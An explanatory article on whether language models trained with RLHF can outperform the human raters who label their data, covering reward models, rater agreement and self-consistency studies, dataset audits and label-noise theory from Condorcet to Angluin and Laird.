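# Learning from unreliable human judgements: can models outperform the raters who supply their training signal?

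## What it would mean for a model to outperform its raters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn in stages. In pretraining, the longest stage, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Its developers then use human judgement to train it to answer questions. They pay people, called raters, to write sample answers, label or score the model's output, and choose between pairs of its answers. The raters' labels, scores and choices make up the training signal, which is what the model learns to match or score well on.

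Raters tire, misread and disagree with one another, and on some subjects most of them believe something false. A model that copied them perfectly would copy their mistakes too. But a model can become more accurate than the people it learnt from, and psychologists documented a simple case as early as 1970. How much more accurate a model can become depends on the kind of mistakes the raters make and on which people count as "the raters".

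### How judgements enter training

Suppose someone with a cold asks a chatbot whether leftover antibiotics will help. The model drafts two answers. One explains that the pills won't help because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. The other is warmer and recommends finishing the packet. A rater reads both and clicks on the one they think is better. Developers collect many thousands of these clicks. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes how developers also collect scores for how far an answer breaks a set of written rules.

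*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained an assistant using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The team hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the team used those rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Finally, the team trained the first model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, using 31,000 prompts with no human labels. In this last step, the reward model's predictions replaced raters' judgements. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting model follows the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

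The arithmetic inside the reward model matters for what follows. Researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, according to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It gives each answer $y$ a number $r(y)$ and takes the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ to be

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}$$

If 70 out of 100 raters choose the first of two answers, the gap in reward that fits their choices is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. This calculation doesn't account for whether the 70 were right. If raters choose a false answer about antibiotics because they believe antibiotics cure colds, the reward model learns to score that answer higher, and training pushes the chatbot towards it.

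RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it beside training on verifiable rewards, which needs no raters because a program can check the answer to, for example, a sum. Raters are still used where no such check exists. Lambert describes the data in that part of training as noisier and the reward model as a stand-in for the real objective.

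### Random error and shared error

A rater who clicks the wrong button or skims the last paragraph makes a random error, which is a mistake independent of what other raters do and of what the same rater does on the next item. Fifty other raters are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same question, so combining everyone's answers tends to cancel it out. Combining answers by vote, average or weighting is called aggregation, and mathematicians have proved that it removes random error under certain conditions.

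Averaging preserves errors that raters share. For example, many raters believe that antibiotics cure colds, and this belief biases their judgements in the same direction on the same kind of question. Recruiting more raters from the same population only makes the wrong answer look better supported.

Some mistakes are consistent in one rater but not shared by the others. For example, one rater may always favour the longer answer. Across a large and varied pool, that bias cancels out, but if the same rater supplies most of the labels, the model cannot distinguish it from the truth.

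### The average rater, the pooled answer and the best rater

A claim that a model "beats humans" may mean that it beats a typical individual, the group's combined answer, or the best individual in the group. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, measured all of these on one task. He had personality-test profiles, each with 11 scores, of 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals had diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every profile from least to most psychotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula, a weighted sum of the 11 scores, to that clinician's own ratings, without using the hospital diagnoses. He then measured the accuracy of the clinicians and their formulas by their correlation with the diagnoses.

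| | Clinicians' own ratings | Formulas fitted to those ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Typical individual (mean of 29) | .28 | .31 |
| All 29 averaged | .35 | .33 |
| Most accurate individual | .39 | .43 |

In 86% of cases the formula was more accurate than the clinician it imitated. But the typical formula, at .31, was less accurate than the average of the clinicians' ratings, and further behind the best clinician. One formula was more accurate than every clinician. It was modelled on the third-ranked clinician, whose own ratings scored only .36. Goldberg could identify this formula because he had the diagnoses. He looked for a way to do so without them, but neither a clinician's consistency nor closeness to the group average reliably predicted which formula was best.

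So a win over the average rater is a modest claim, since a plain vote will often achieve as much. A win over the pooled answer means that training has added something beyond voting. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use their title word for a win over the best individual, and report a chess model that sometimes played better than every player whose games it had learnt from. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, write the condition as

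$$R(h) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

where $R$ is average performance on a test, $h$ is the trained model and $f_i$ is the $i$-th expert. Even this does not guarantee a win over the group, because a pooled answer can itself be better than any individual who contributed to it.

### Why a copy can be better than the original

Goldberg's explanation was that clinicians have off days and formulas do not. He made it precise with an equation for the accuracy of the formula minus the accuracy of the clinician:

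$$\Delta = G R_e (1 - R_s) - C\sqrt{1 - R_e^2}\sqrt{1 - R_s^2}$$

Here $G R_e$ is the formula's own accuracy, $R_s$ measures how closely the clinician's ratings follow the formula, and $C$ measures valid insight that a weighted sum misses. For the typical clinician, $G R_e$ was .31, $R_s$ was .77 and $C$ was .08. Perfect consistency therefore added about .07 to accuracy and losing the insight subtracted a little under .05, so the formula was nearly .03 more accurate than the clinician. The averaged ratings of all 29 clinicians, however, were more accurate than their formula, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

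The method's limit was already clear. Goldberg quotes a 1965 book by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who observed that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a formula fitted to their judgements will reproduce it.

Robyn Dawes found the same effect in 1971 with a graduate admissions committee. The committee's ratings of applicants correlated .19 with the faculty's later ratings of the students, while a formula fitted to the committee's ratings correlated .25. (Dawes noted in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the committee's figure was based on only 23 students.) At first he agreed with Goldberg that the judges had sound principles but followed them poorly.

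Dawes took it back a year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972). He replaced the weights fitted to the judges with random ones, keeping only the direction in which each score should count. Over 10,000 random draws, the average formula reached .39 on the admissions data, compared with .25 from imitating the committee. Giving every score equal weight reached .48. On Goldberg's clinical data, random weights reached .30, almost as high as the imitations. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from adding up the right variables consistently, and little from any wisdom in the judges' weights.

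*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies covering 52 judgement tasks. The formula was more accurate than the judge in 42 of the tasks. The average gain in correlation was real but small, at .07 (95% confidence interval .01 to .13). The gain was .12 over novices and .03 over experts, and the gain over experts is hard to tell from zero. However, the analysis did not find clear evidence that expertise explained the difference.

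### Where an advantage can come from

Errors can cancel across many labels. Abreu and colleagues show this in a deliberately artificial setting. They invented a web of facts about fictional entities, so that nothing in a model's earlier training could help, and created simulated experts who each had a random selection of the facts wrong. A small language model trained on the writings of 100 experts, each right only 20% of the time, answered over 80% of questions correctly. This works because the experts make different mistakes. If a fifth of them name the right city and the others each name a different wrong one, the right city is still the most common answer, and a model set to give its single most probable answer will give that one. When the model instead sampled its answers in proportion to their probability, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own 20%. The method would also fail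 on a yes-or-no question, because everyone who is wrong gives the same answer, so a group that is 20% right votes for the wrong side.

Abreu and colleagues concede that non-experts often share the same misconceptions. They argue that this matters less when people write mostly about what they know, because most of the text on each subject then comes from people who understand it. A model can then do well by following the majority view on each subject.

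An advantage can also come from what the model already knows. A model that read medical textbooks in pretraining has information about colds that did not come from the raters. Their labels may then serve mainly to show it that the task is to pick the true answer. In principle, the model's prior knowledge could correct an error that the raters share. But this could also fail badly, because the pretraining text has human authors with misconceptions of their own, and enough wrong labels may simply teach the model to give the answer raters expect. Dawes's random weights are loosely similar, in that much of the accuracy lay in the form of the formula and did not have to come from the judges' ratings.

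A model may also outperform its raters because it has more information or time when it judges. It can search the web, or spend the equivalent of an hour on a claim that a rater had thirty seconds for. That may be very useful, but it isn't learning from the raters, who might do as well with the same documents and time. To isolate learning, a study has to rule out this advantage. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) does so for predictions of UK employment tribunal outcomes by giving law PhD students the same case summaries and claim descriptions as the models. A human expert with access to the full judgments labelled the outcomes of 1,128 claims, which provided a reference for judging both the students and the models. The training labels came from a cheaper source, a language model that extracted 32,030 of them from tribunal judgments, and they included parsing errors. Training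 on labels known to be cheap, partial or flawed is called weak supervision.

### The measurement problem

Suppose raters answer yes-or-no questions and are right 70% of the time. A perfect model graded against the raters' labels, with one label per question, would score only 70%, because it disagrees with the rater whenever the rater is wrong.

Unreliable labels lower the maximum score and also shrink the differences between models. If a model is right with probability $a$, the labels are right with probability $q$, and their errors are independent, the two agree with probability $aq + (1-a)(1-q)$. With $q$ at 0.7, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 66%, and one that is no better than the raters scores 58%, so a 20-point gap in accuracy becomes an 8-point gap in score. If a model shares the raters' errors, the ranking can reverse. For example, if all the wrong labels come from one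 popular misconception, a model that has learned the misconception can score 100% while a perfect model scores 70%.

Showing that a model outperforms its raters requires ground truth, meaning a correct answer fixed by something other than those raters. A majority vote can reduce random errors but not errors the raters share, and new raters may share them too. Ouyang and colleagues had people who produced none of the training data compare the outputs, and they preferred the new model to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors did. This rules out a model that has merely learnt the quirks of 40 individuals, but the model could still have learnt a mistake both groups make. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), calls it "perilous" to grade a model with the same pool of people who trained it, since a good grade shows that the model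 fits their judgements, not that those judgements capture what matters.

Experts are the usual substitute for ground truth, although professional fact-checkers disagree with one another too. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, 2026) describes an automated judge of the neutrality of texts. Its F1 score against expert consensus is 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Scoring the judge against the consensus is a sensible test of whether it has captured what the experts think, but it cannot show that the judge is better than they are, because every departure from the consensus counts as an error, even when the judge is right.

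Some tasks have better standards for comparison, such as the result of a chess game, whether a bankruptcy happened, or facts the experimenter invented. Often, though, the best available standard is another human judgement made with fuller information, such as Goldberg's hospital diagnoses.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

A model can outperform its raters only on questions that have a correct answer. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, and civil liberties groups objected that the new bullets caused far worse injuries. Dawes recounts how two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, asked policymakers what a bullet ought to achieve and asked ballistics experts how each available bullet performed on those criteria. Groups disagree strongly about how much injury a given bullet causes, but that question has a correct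 answer, and a model could be closer to it than most of the people arguing. The policymakers also could not agree on how to weigh an officer's safety against the risk of injury to the person shot, which is a different kind of question that no ballistics test could have settled. Hammond and Adelman proposed equal weights, which led them to a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was also less likely to injure them. The council accepted it.

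It is unclear what outperforming the raters would mean on the question of weights or on matters of taste. In one of Lambert's examples, a user panicking about a presentation the next day gets either a brisk reply or a comforting one. A model might predict a given person's preference more accurately than that person's friends would, but there is no further fact about which reply is better that every rater could have missed. Real ratings tend to mix these questions with questions of fact. A rater who picks the warm answer about antibiotics may believe it or may only like its tone, and the recorded choice is the same either way.

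## Measurements of how often raters disagree and err

Researchers often measure how much raters disagree with each other, because that only takes two people labelling the same items. They less often check whether a rater gives the same answer when asked twice. They seldom measure error, because that requires ground truth, which preference data usually lacks. High agreement and consistency don't guarantee accuracy, since raters who share a false belief can all give the same wrong answer each time they are asked.

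### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It can be high for uninteresting reasons. Suppose two raters check 100 chatbot answers for dangerous advice, and each flags 10 and passes 90. They both pass 83 of the answers and both flag 3, so they agree on 86%. But two people who each flagged 10 answers at random would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

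$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.86 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.22$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If each rater had flagged 50 answers and they had still agreed on 86%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.72.

Real data can be more extreme than this. Two annotators checking test material for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use remembered preferences, agreed on 97.75% of their judgements on one question. They would have agreed on 97.77% by chance, so kappa was −0.010. Both almost always gave the common answer, so their high agreement is very weak evidence that they could spot the exceptions.

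For ratings on a scale, weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing among these measures, recommends publishing confidence intervals with them, because a single number looks more precise than it is.

### Agreement rates in preference data

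The newest figures vary a lot. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of language models' social intelligence, three annotators chose among four labels for each item. All three agreed on 39% of items, only two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. This means that two annotators agreed about 57% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guessing.

People who compared research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) gave exactly the same verdict only 44% of the time (95% confidence interval 30% to 58%). They contradicted each other in only 10% of cases. In most of the mismatches, one person called a tie and the other chose a winner. Unanimity is rarer with five judges per item, and *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports it for about 25% of items.

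Other tasks produce much higher agreement. Pairs of human annotators agreed nearly 80% of the time in *TaP* (2025), and the scores of nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.967. How often people disagree about chatbot answers therefore depends on the question, the answers and the options raters can choose from.

Two large public datasets give a better idea of the data used to train reward models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual annotators' labels for MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2,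 24% did. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

Disagreement was also a problem in early RLHF work. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a figure of 63% agreement between researchers and raters for the preference dataset Anthropic published in 2022. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that most major RLHF papers left agreement statistics out of their methods sections.

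If two people choose between two answers, are equally accurate and err independently, 63% agreement implies that each is right about 75% of the time, since 0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63. (Wu puts the implied noise lower, at 10–15%.) The calculation overestimates accuracy if raters tend to make the same mistakes, because shared mistakes raise agreement. It is also meaningless for pairs where neither answer is better.

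### How often raters disagree with themselves

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers, with and without personal information, to questions they had asked in the past. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

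These people were judging answers to their own questions, so they had plenty of context. The sample is small. If a rater usually prefers one answer in each pair and picks it with the same probability each time, 68% self-agreement means that the rater picks it 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Two raters with identical preferences would also agree only 68% of the time. So a good part of the disagreement in preference data could come from people whose preferences don't really differ.

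Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for the same instability in PRISM and PluriHarms, two existing datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. Where one person had rated a pair of near-identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One rater saw the same exchange three times, in which a user typed "Hello" and the chatbot greeted them back, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cite a 2025 study in which annotators were inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

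Raters are more consistent on some tasks than on others. When annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated the similarity of two texts a second time, every repeat rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. Similarity may be easier to judge than quality.

Language models are usually more consistent than people when they repeat a judgement, and developers sometimes treat this as a reason to replace raters with models. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) found that a model's repeated annotations of research papers were more consistent than those of human annotators, but rightly cautions that a model can reproduce the same bias on every run.

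Direct measurements of error are rarer, but some exist for questions with a known answer. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2021 experiment in which untrained annotators did no better than chance at telling GPT-3's text from text written by people. Expertise doesn't always help. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. Eye specialists and fact-checkers also disagree among themselves.

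### An audit with reward models as the yardstick

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) audited Anthropic-HH, the 2022 dataset mentioned above, in which raters chose the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. They had no ground truth, so they took eight high-scoring reward models from a public leaderboard and counted, for each pair of answers, how many scored the human's choice higher than the alternative.

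None of the eight committee members agreed with the rater's label on 7.11% of pairs, and only one to three agreed on another 18.66%. Together, these low-agreement labels make up over a quarter of the total. The share was 39% for harmlessness pairs and 21% for helpfulness pairs. Some of the labels look plainly wrong. For example, when a user asked what to buy their dog for Christmas, the rater preferred an answer that suggested asking the dog to one that suggested a bed and toys.

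Three people then relabelled 160 pairs, 40 from each level of agreement. This time they could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad", and they explained their choices. Yeh and colleagues used these explanations to identify six causes of unreliability. The table gives each cause's share of three kinds of problem pair.

| Cause | No reward model agreed, and the relabellers reversed the label | Both answers were bad | The relabellers disagreed |
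|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria for a good answer | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds on the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both answers | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both answers | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Clear mislabelling is the main explanation only in the first column, whose pairs come from the 7% of the dataset that no reward model supported. Clear mislabelling in that column therefore makes up less than 5% of the dataset, well below the headline figure of a quarter. Much of the rest arose because raters had to pick a winner between two bad answers, or because people wanted different things.

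The audit treats a human label as unreliable when eight models reject it, which assumes part of what is in question, that the models judge better than the rater. These models were trained on preference data and ranked on the leaderboard by how well they matched recorded preferences. If all eight score longer answers too highly, for example, they will reject the label of a rater who rightly preferred the shorter one. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not match true human preferences.

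The relabelling provides some independent support, because the three relabellers agreed with the original label more often when more reward models agreed with it. But the groups were small, and the relabellers' agreement with one another was only fair to moderate.

Yeh and colleagues also cleaned the dataset, flipping the labels that no reward model supported and removing the harmlessness pairs with low support. On 100 prompts, a chatbot trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of comparisons with one trained on the original data. The judge was GPT-4o, another model, so this result is also circular.

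### Swapped answers and flipped labels

Wu adapted a psychology experiment on choice blindness. In the original, people choose between two faces, the experimenter secretly swaps the photographs, and most people then explain a choice they never made. Wu recruited 50 online workers, each of whom compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic-HH. After some choices, a new page showed the selected answer, without the other beside it, and asked the worker to justify the choice. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer under a heading that presented it as the one the worker had selected.

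Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an answer explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star. They praised the other answer as "specific and accurate" when shown it, although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

The 91% of swaps that drew no objection fall into three groups. In 34.5% of all swaps, the justification described the answer that the person had really chosen, so they probably remembered it and barely read the page. In another 35.5%, the justification was too vague to trace to either answer. Participants clearly defended the substitute in only 21%. The experiment shows that people's explanations are poor evidence that they had a firm preference, but it does not show that their original choices were wrong, because the swap came after the choice. Participants also agreed with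 the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This result is less striking but may matter more for training.

In a separate simulation that used none of the swapped answers, Wu tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu randomly flipped between 10% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic-HH and trained two small reward models on them, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. For the smaller model, the average gap in reward between the preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were flipped. For the larger model, it halved at about 33%. But accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and 4.5 points with 30% flipped.

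Under the Bradley–Terry model, random label flips shrink the gap in reward between two answers, but the better answer still scores higher as long as fewer than half the labels flip. If raters prefer an answer with probability $P$ and a share $s$ of labels flips at random, the recorded probability becomes $s + (1-2s)P$. With $P$ at 70% and $s$ at 20%, that is 62%, and the gap in reward falls from 0.85 to 0.49.

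Errors on close calls did far more harm than errors on clear ones. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in reward, the signal nearly disappeared, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Real raters presumably err more on close calls, though not on every one. Wu also used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels flipped, the reward model's picks scored no better than random ones under the model trained on unflipped labels. Yet its own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, which a developer watching only those scores would have seen as steady improvement.

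### Which causes a better learner could correct

Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted a sample of disagreements by cause, by hand, allowing several causes for each. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Unclear requests were a factor in 20% and 22% respectively, and mistakes or broken output in the answers were a factor in 14% and 24%. They concluded that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator error. However, a model can do better than its raters only where they missed a correct answer.

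Slips are the easy case. They are random errors, so other labels on similar questions will outweigh them.

Errors are harder to correct when they come from missing knowledge. A model can still learn the right answer if raters' wrong answers differ from one another or if it learned the right one in pretraining. But if most raters lack the same fact or share a weakness for flattery, a model that relies on their labels alone will learn their errors.

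When an item is ambiguous, raters may disagree without any of them making a mistake. In HelpSteer2, for example, one user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described itself as a server, and the other displayed a prompt and waited for commands. A better model could ask what the user meant or predict how raters would split, but it could not find a single right label.

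Raters can also understand an item but apply different standards to it. Jafari and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists practise with the same scoring guide for 90 minutes, then score 360 chatbot replies to invented users with mental health problems. Their intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement, still ranged from only 0.087 to 0.295 across eight criteria, below the common minimum of 0.40. They disagreed more about replies on suicide than about replies on attention deficit disorder.

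The lowest figure was for whether the chatbot was clear about its limits. One psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of replies a 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. An average of their scores corresponds to neither standard. Once someone decides which standard applies, there is a correct answer about whether a reply meets it, and a model might well apply that standard more consistently than a psychiatrist.

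When raters disagree because their values differ, a learner has no error to correct, although the dispute may contain a factual question, as the one over the Denver bullets did. Among psychiatrists rating chat replies, one put avoiding harm first, while another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat and not try again. A researcher could measure how often cold replies drive people away.

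### Whether to average disagreement away

Many researchers argue that disagreement among raters contains information that developers should keep. Xu and Jurgens trace this view, known as perspectivism, to critiques from 2015 of the idea that every item has one true label. They point out that a majority vote can override the few raters who know the subject, or the minority whom a remark offends. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly argues that pooling preferences hides when a question has several acceptable answers. Jafari and colleagues recommend training methods that learn from expert disagreement instead of a consensus score.

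Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as decisively when annotators were split as when they agreed. A reward model they trained to predict a spread of scores was better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones, with an AUROC 0.16 higher (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that some recorded ratings don't reflect a real preference. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave near-random answers when asked the same policy question months apart. Among 44 cases in PRISM where someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart, Ghafouri and colleagues classed 57% as having no real preference behind them, and only one as a genuine but unsettled view. One person gave a greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100, and keeping all three would preserve nothing about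 that person's values.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and that removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This does not show that the consistent raters were right, because someone who scores everything 100 is perfectly consistent. Part of the pattern may come from raters who score near the top of the scale. The researchers leave open whether filtering raters this way produces better reward models.

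Both arguments have less force on questions of fact. If 60% of raters think antibiotics cure colds, a chatbot might use that information to explain the point more carefully, but it should not give the false answer 60% of the weight. To tell a slip from a settled belief or a difference in values, a developer needs each rater's separate answers and some items that the same rater has judged more than once. Many datasets provide neither. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally included only combined labels, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used RLHF datasets seldom include repeat ratings of the same output by the same person.

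## Mathematical results on when rater error can be removed

Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which a developer can recover correct answers from raters who are often wrong. Under some of these conditions, a learner can in principle become almost perfectly accurate using labels that are wrong 40% of the time. But each result depends on an assumption about how raters err, and most of these assumptions fail when raters make the same mistakes.

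### Voting

Suppose $n$ raters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. If $n$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

where each term is the chance that exactly $k$ raters are right. The French mathematician Condorcet published this result in 1785. If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority of eleven is right 92% of the time, and a majority of 25 is right 98% of the time. It also works in reverse. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right just 25% of the time.

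The formula assumes that a rater has the same chance of being right on every question. Suppose instead that raters are right 85% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 10% of the time on the other fifth, perhaps because those concern a popular myth. Their average accuracy is still 70% (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10), but voting helps much less.

| Number of raters | Majority accuracy, same 70% chance on every question | Majority accuracy, a fifth of questions about a myth |
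|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

As raters are added, the vote soon gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the myth questions wrong, so its accuracy stays near 80%. In general, the accuracy of a very large vote is the share of questions on which a rater is more likely to be right than wrong. This can be lower than a single rater's accuracy. For example, raters who are always right on 40% of questions and right 45% of the time on the others average 67%, but a vote among a thousand of them would be right on only about 40%.

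Statisticians often express the effect of shared errors as an effective number of votes. If the errors of any two raters have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ raters are equivalent to about $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. In the myth example $\rho$ is 0.43, so nine raters are equivalent to about two independent ones, and adding more raters can't raise that number above about 2.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar figure for panels of language models that grade other models' answers. It also finds that established ways of combining votes don't close the gap between the panels' accuracy and what Condorcet's formula predicts.

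Shared errors also inflate accuracy estimates based on agreement. In the myth example, two raters agree on 76% of questions, and someone who assumed their errors were independent would conclude that each was right 86% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) warns about this kind of mistake when language models act as judges, since they often share training data.

### Labels that flip at random

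Voting needs several labels per item. A model can instead learn from one label per item if it can find a pattern that holds across many items.

Suppose an item $x$ has true label $y$, which is 0 or 1, and a fraction $e$ of labels flips at random. The recorded label $\tilde{y}$ is 1 if the true label is 1 and did not flip, or if the true label is 0 and did:

$$P(\tilde{y}=1 \mid x) = (1-e)\,P(y=1 \mid x) + e\,\big(1 - P(y=1 \mid x)\big) = e + (1-2e)\,P(y=1 \mid x)$$

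If $e$ is below one half, the probability of a recorded 1 rises with the probability of a true 1, and both equal one half at the same point. So whichever label is more likely to be recorded is also more likely to be true, and a model that predicts the recorded labels as well as possible will give correct answers. The theorem in *Transcendence* on models that outperform every expert they learnt from relies on errors cancelling in a similar way.

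Angluin and Laird proved a matching result for imperfect models in 1988, and Diochnos (2026) gives it in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. If labels are flipped at random at rate $e$, a model with true error rate $R$ disagrees with the noisy labels at an expected rate of $e + (1-2e)R$. A more accurate model therefore disagrees with the noisy labels less, so random flips don't change the ranking of models. This fits the small loss of accuracy in Wu's simulation of flipped preference labels.

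Flipping each label with probability $e$ shrinks the gap between any two models' scores to $1-2e$ of its true size, so detecting the gap takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels.

| Labels flipped | Multiple of the data needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 6.25 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 45% | 100 |
| 49% | 2,500 |

Angluin and Laird also calculated how many labels are enough. Suppose a learner considers a fixed set of $|H|$ rules, one of which is correct, and picks the rule that disagrees least with the labels. Its true error will be below $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of labels $m$ satisfies

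$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2 (1-2e)^2} \ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$$

With 1,000 rules, an error limit of 5% and 95% confidence, the learner needs about 53,000 labels if 30% are flipped and 212,000 if 40% are. These figures are cautious, and Laird proved a tighter bound. The number of labels needed grows slowly with the number of rules considered. Finding the best rule can also take an impractical amount of computation. Diochnos shows that this can happen even when every rule is a list of conditions that must all hold.

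The learner doesn't need to know $e$ in advance. If the correct rule is among the candidates, its expected rate of disagreement with the labels is $e$, and no other rule is expected to do better. The lowest disagreement rate in a large sample therefore estimates how often the raters err. Diochnos describes a procedure that tries an upper limit for $e$ of 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, collecting more data at each step until $e$ appears to be below the limit.

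This method can estimate rater error without ground truth, but it captures only random error. If the raters all share a false belief, a rule that includes that belief fits their labels best, so the estimate overstates their accuracy.

### Flip rates that vary

Real raters often make one kind of mistake more than another. If raters miss 40% of false claims and wrongly flag 5% of true ones, the probability that they flag a claim is 0.05 + 0.55 × P(false). A model that predicts flags will still rank claims correctly, because the probability of a flag rises with the probability that the claim is false. However, a claim with even odds of being false gets a flag only 32.5% of the time. If the model rejects claims only when a flag is more likely than not, it will accept claims with up to an 82% chance of being false. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) points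 out that this threshold is the only difficulty, since a model can learn the ranking from the noisy labels alone. A developer could set the threshold by checking a sample of claims.

Some items are also harder to label than others. Diochnos discusses Massart noise, in which the flip rate varies by item but stays below one half. The correct rule still fits the labels best, because the most likely label for each item is the right one. But the ranking of imperfect rules can change. Suppose rule A gets 10% of items wrong, all of them easy items that raters never mislabel. Rule B gets 15% wrong, all of them hard items that raters mislabel 40% of the time. Rule A's mistakes add 10 points to its disagreement with the labels, while rule B's add only 3 (15 × (1 − 2 × 0.4)). Training would choose rule B, although rule A is more accurate. This could happen to any model that is too simple to learn the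 correct rule.

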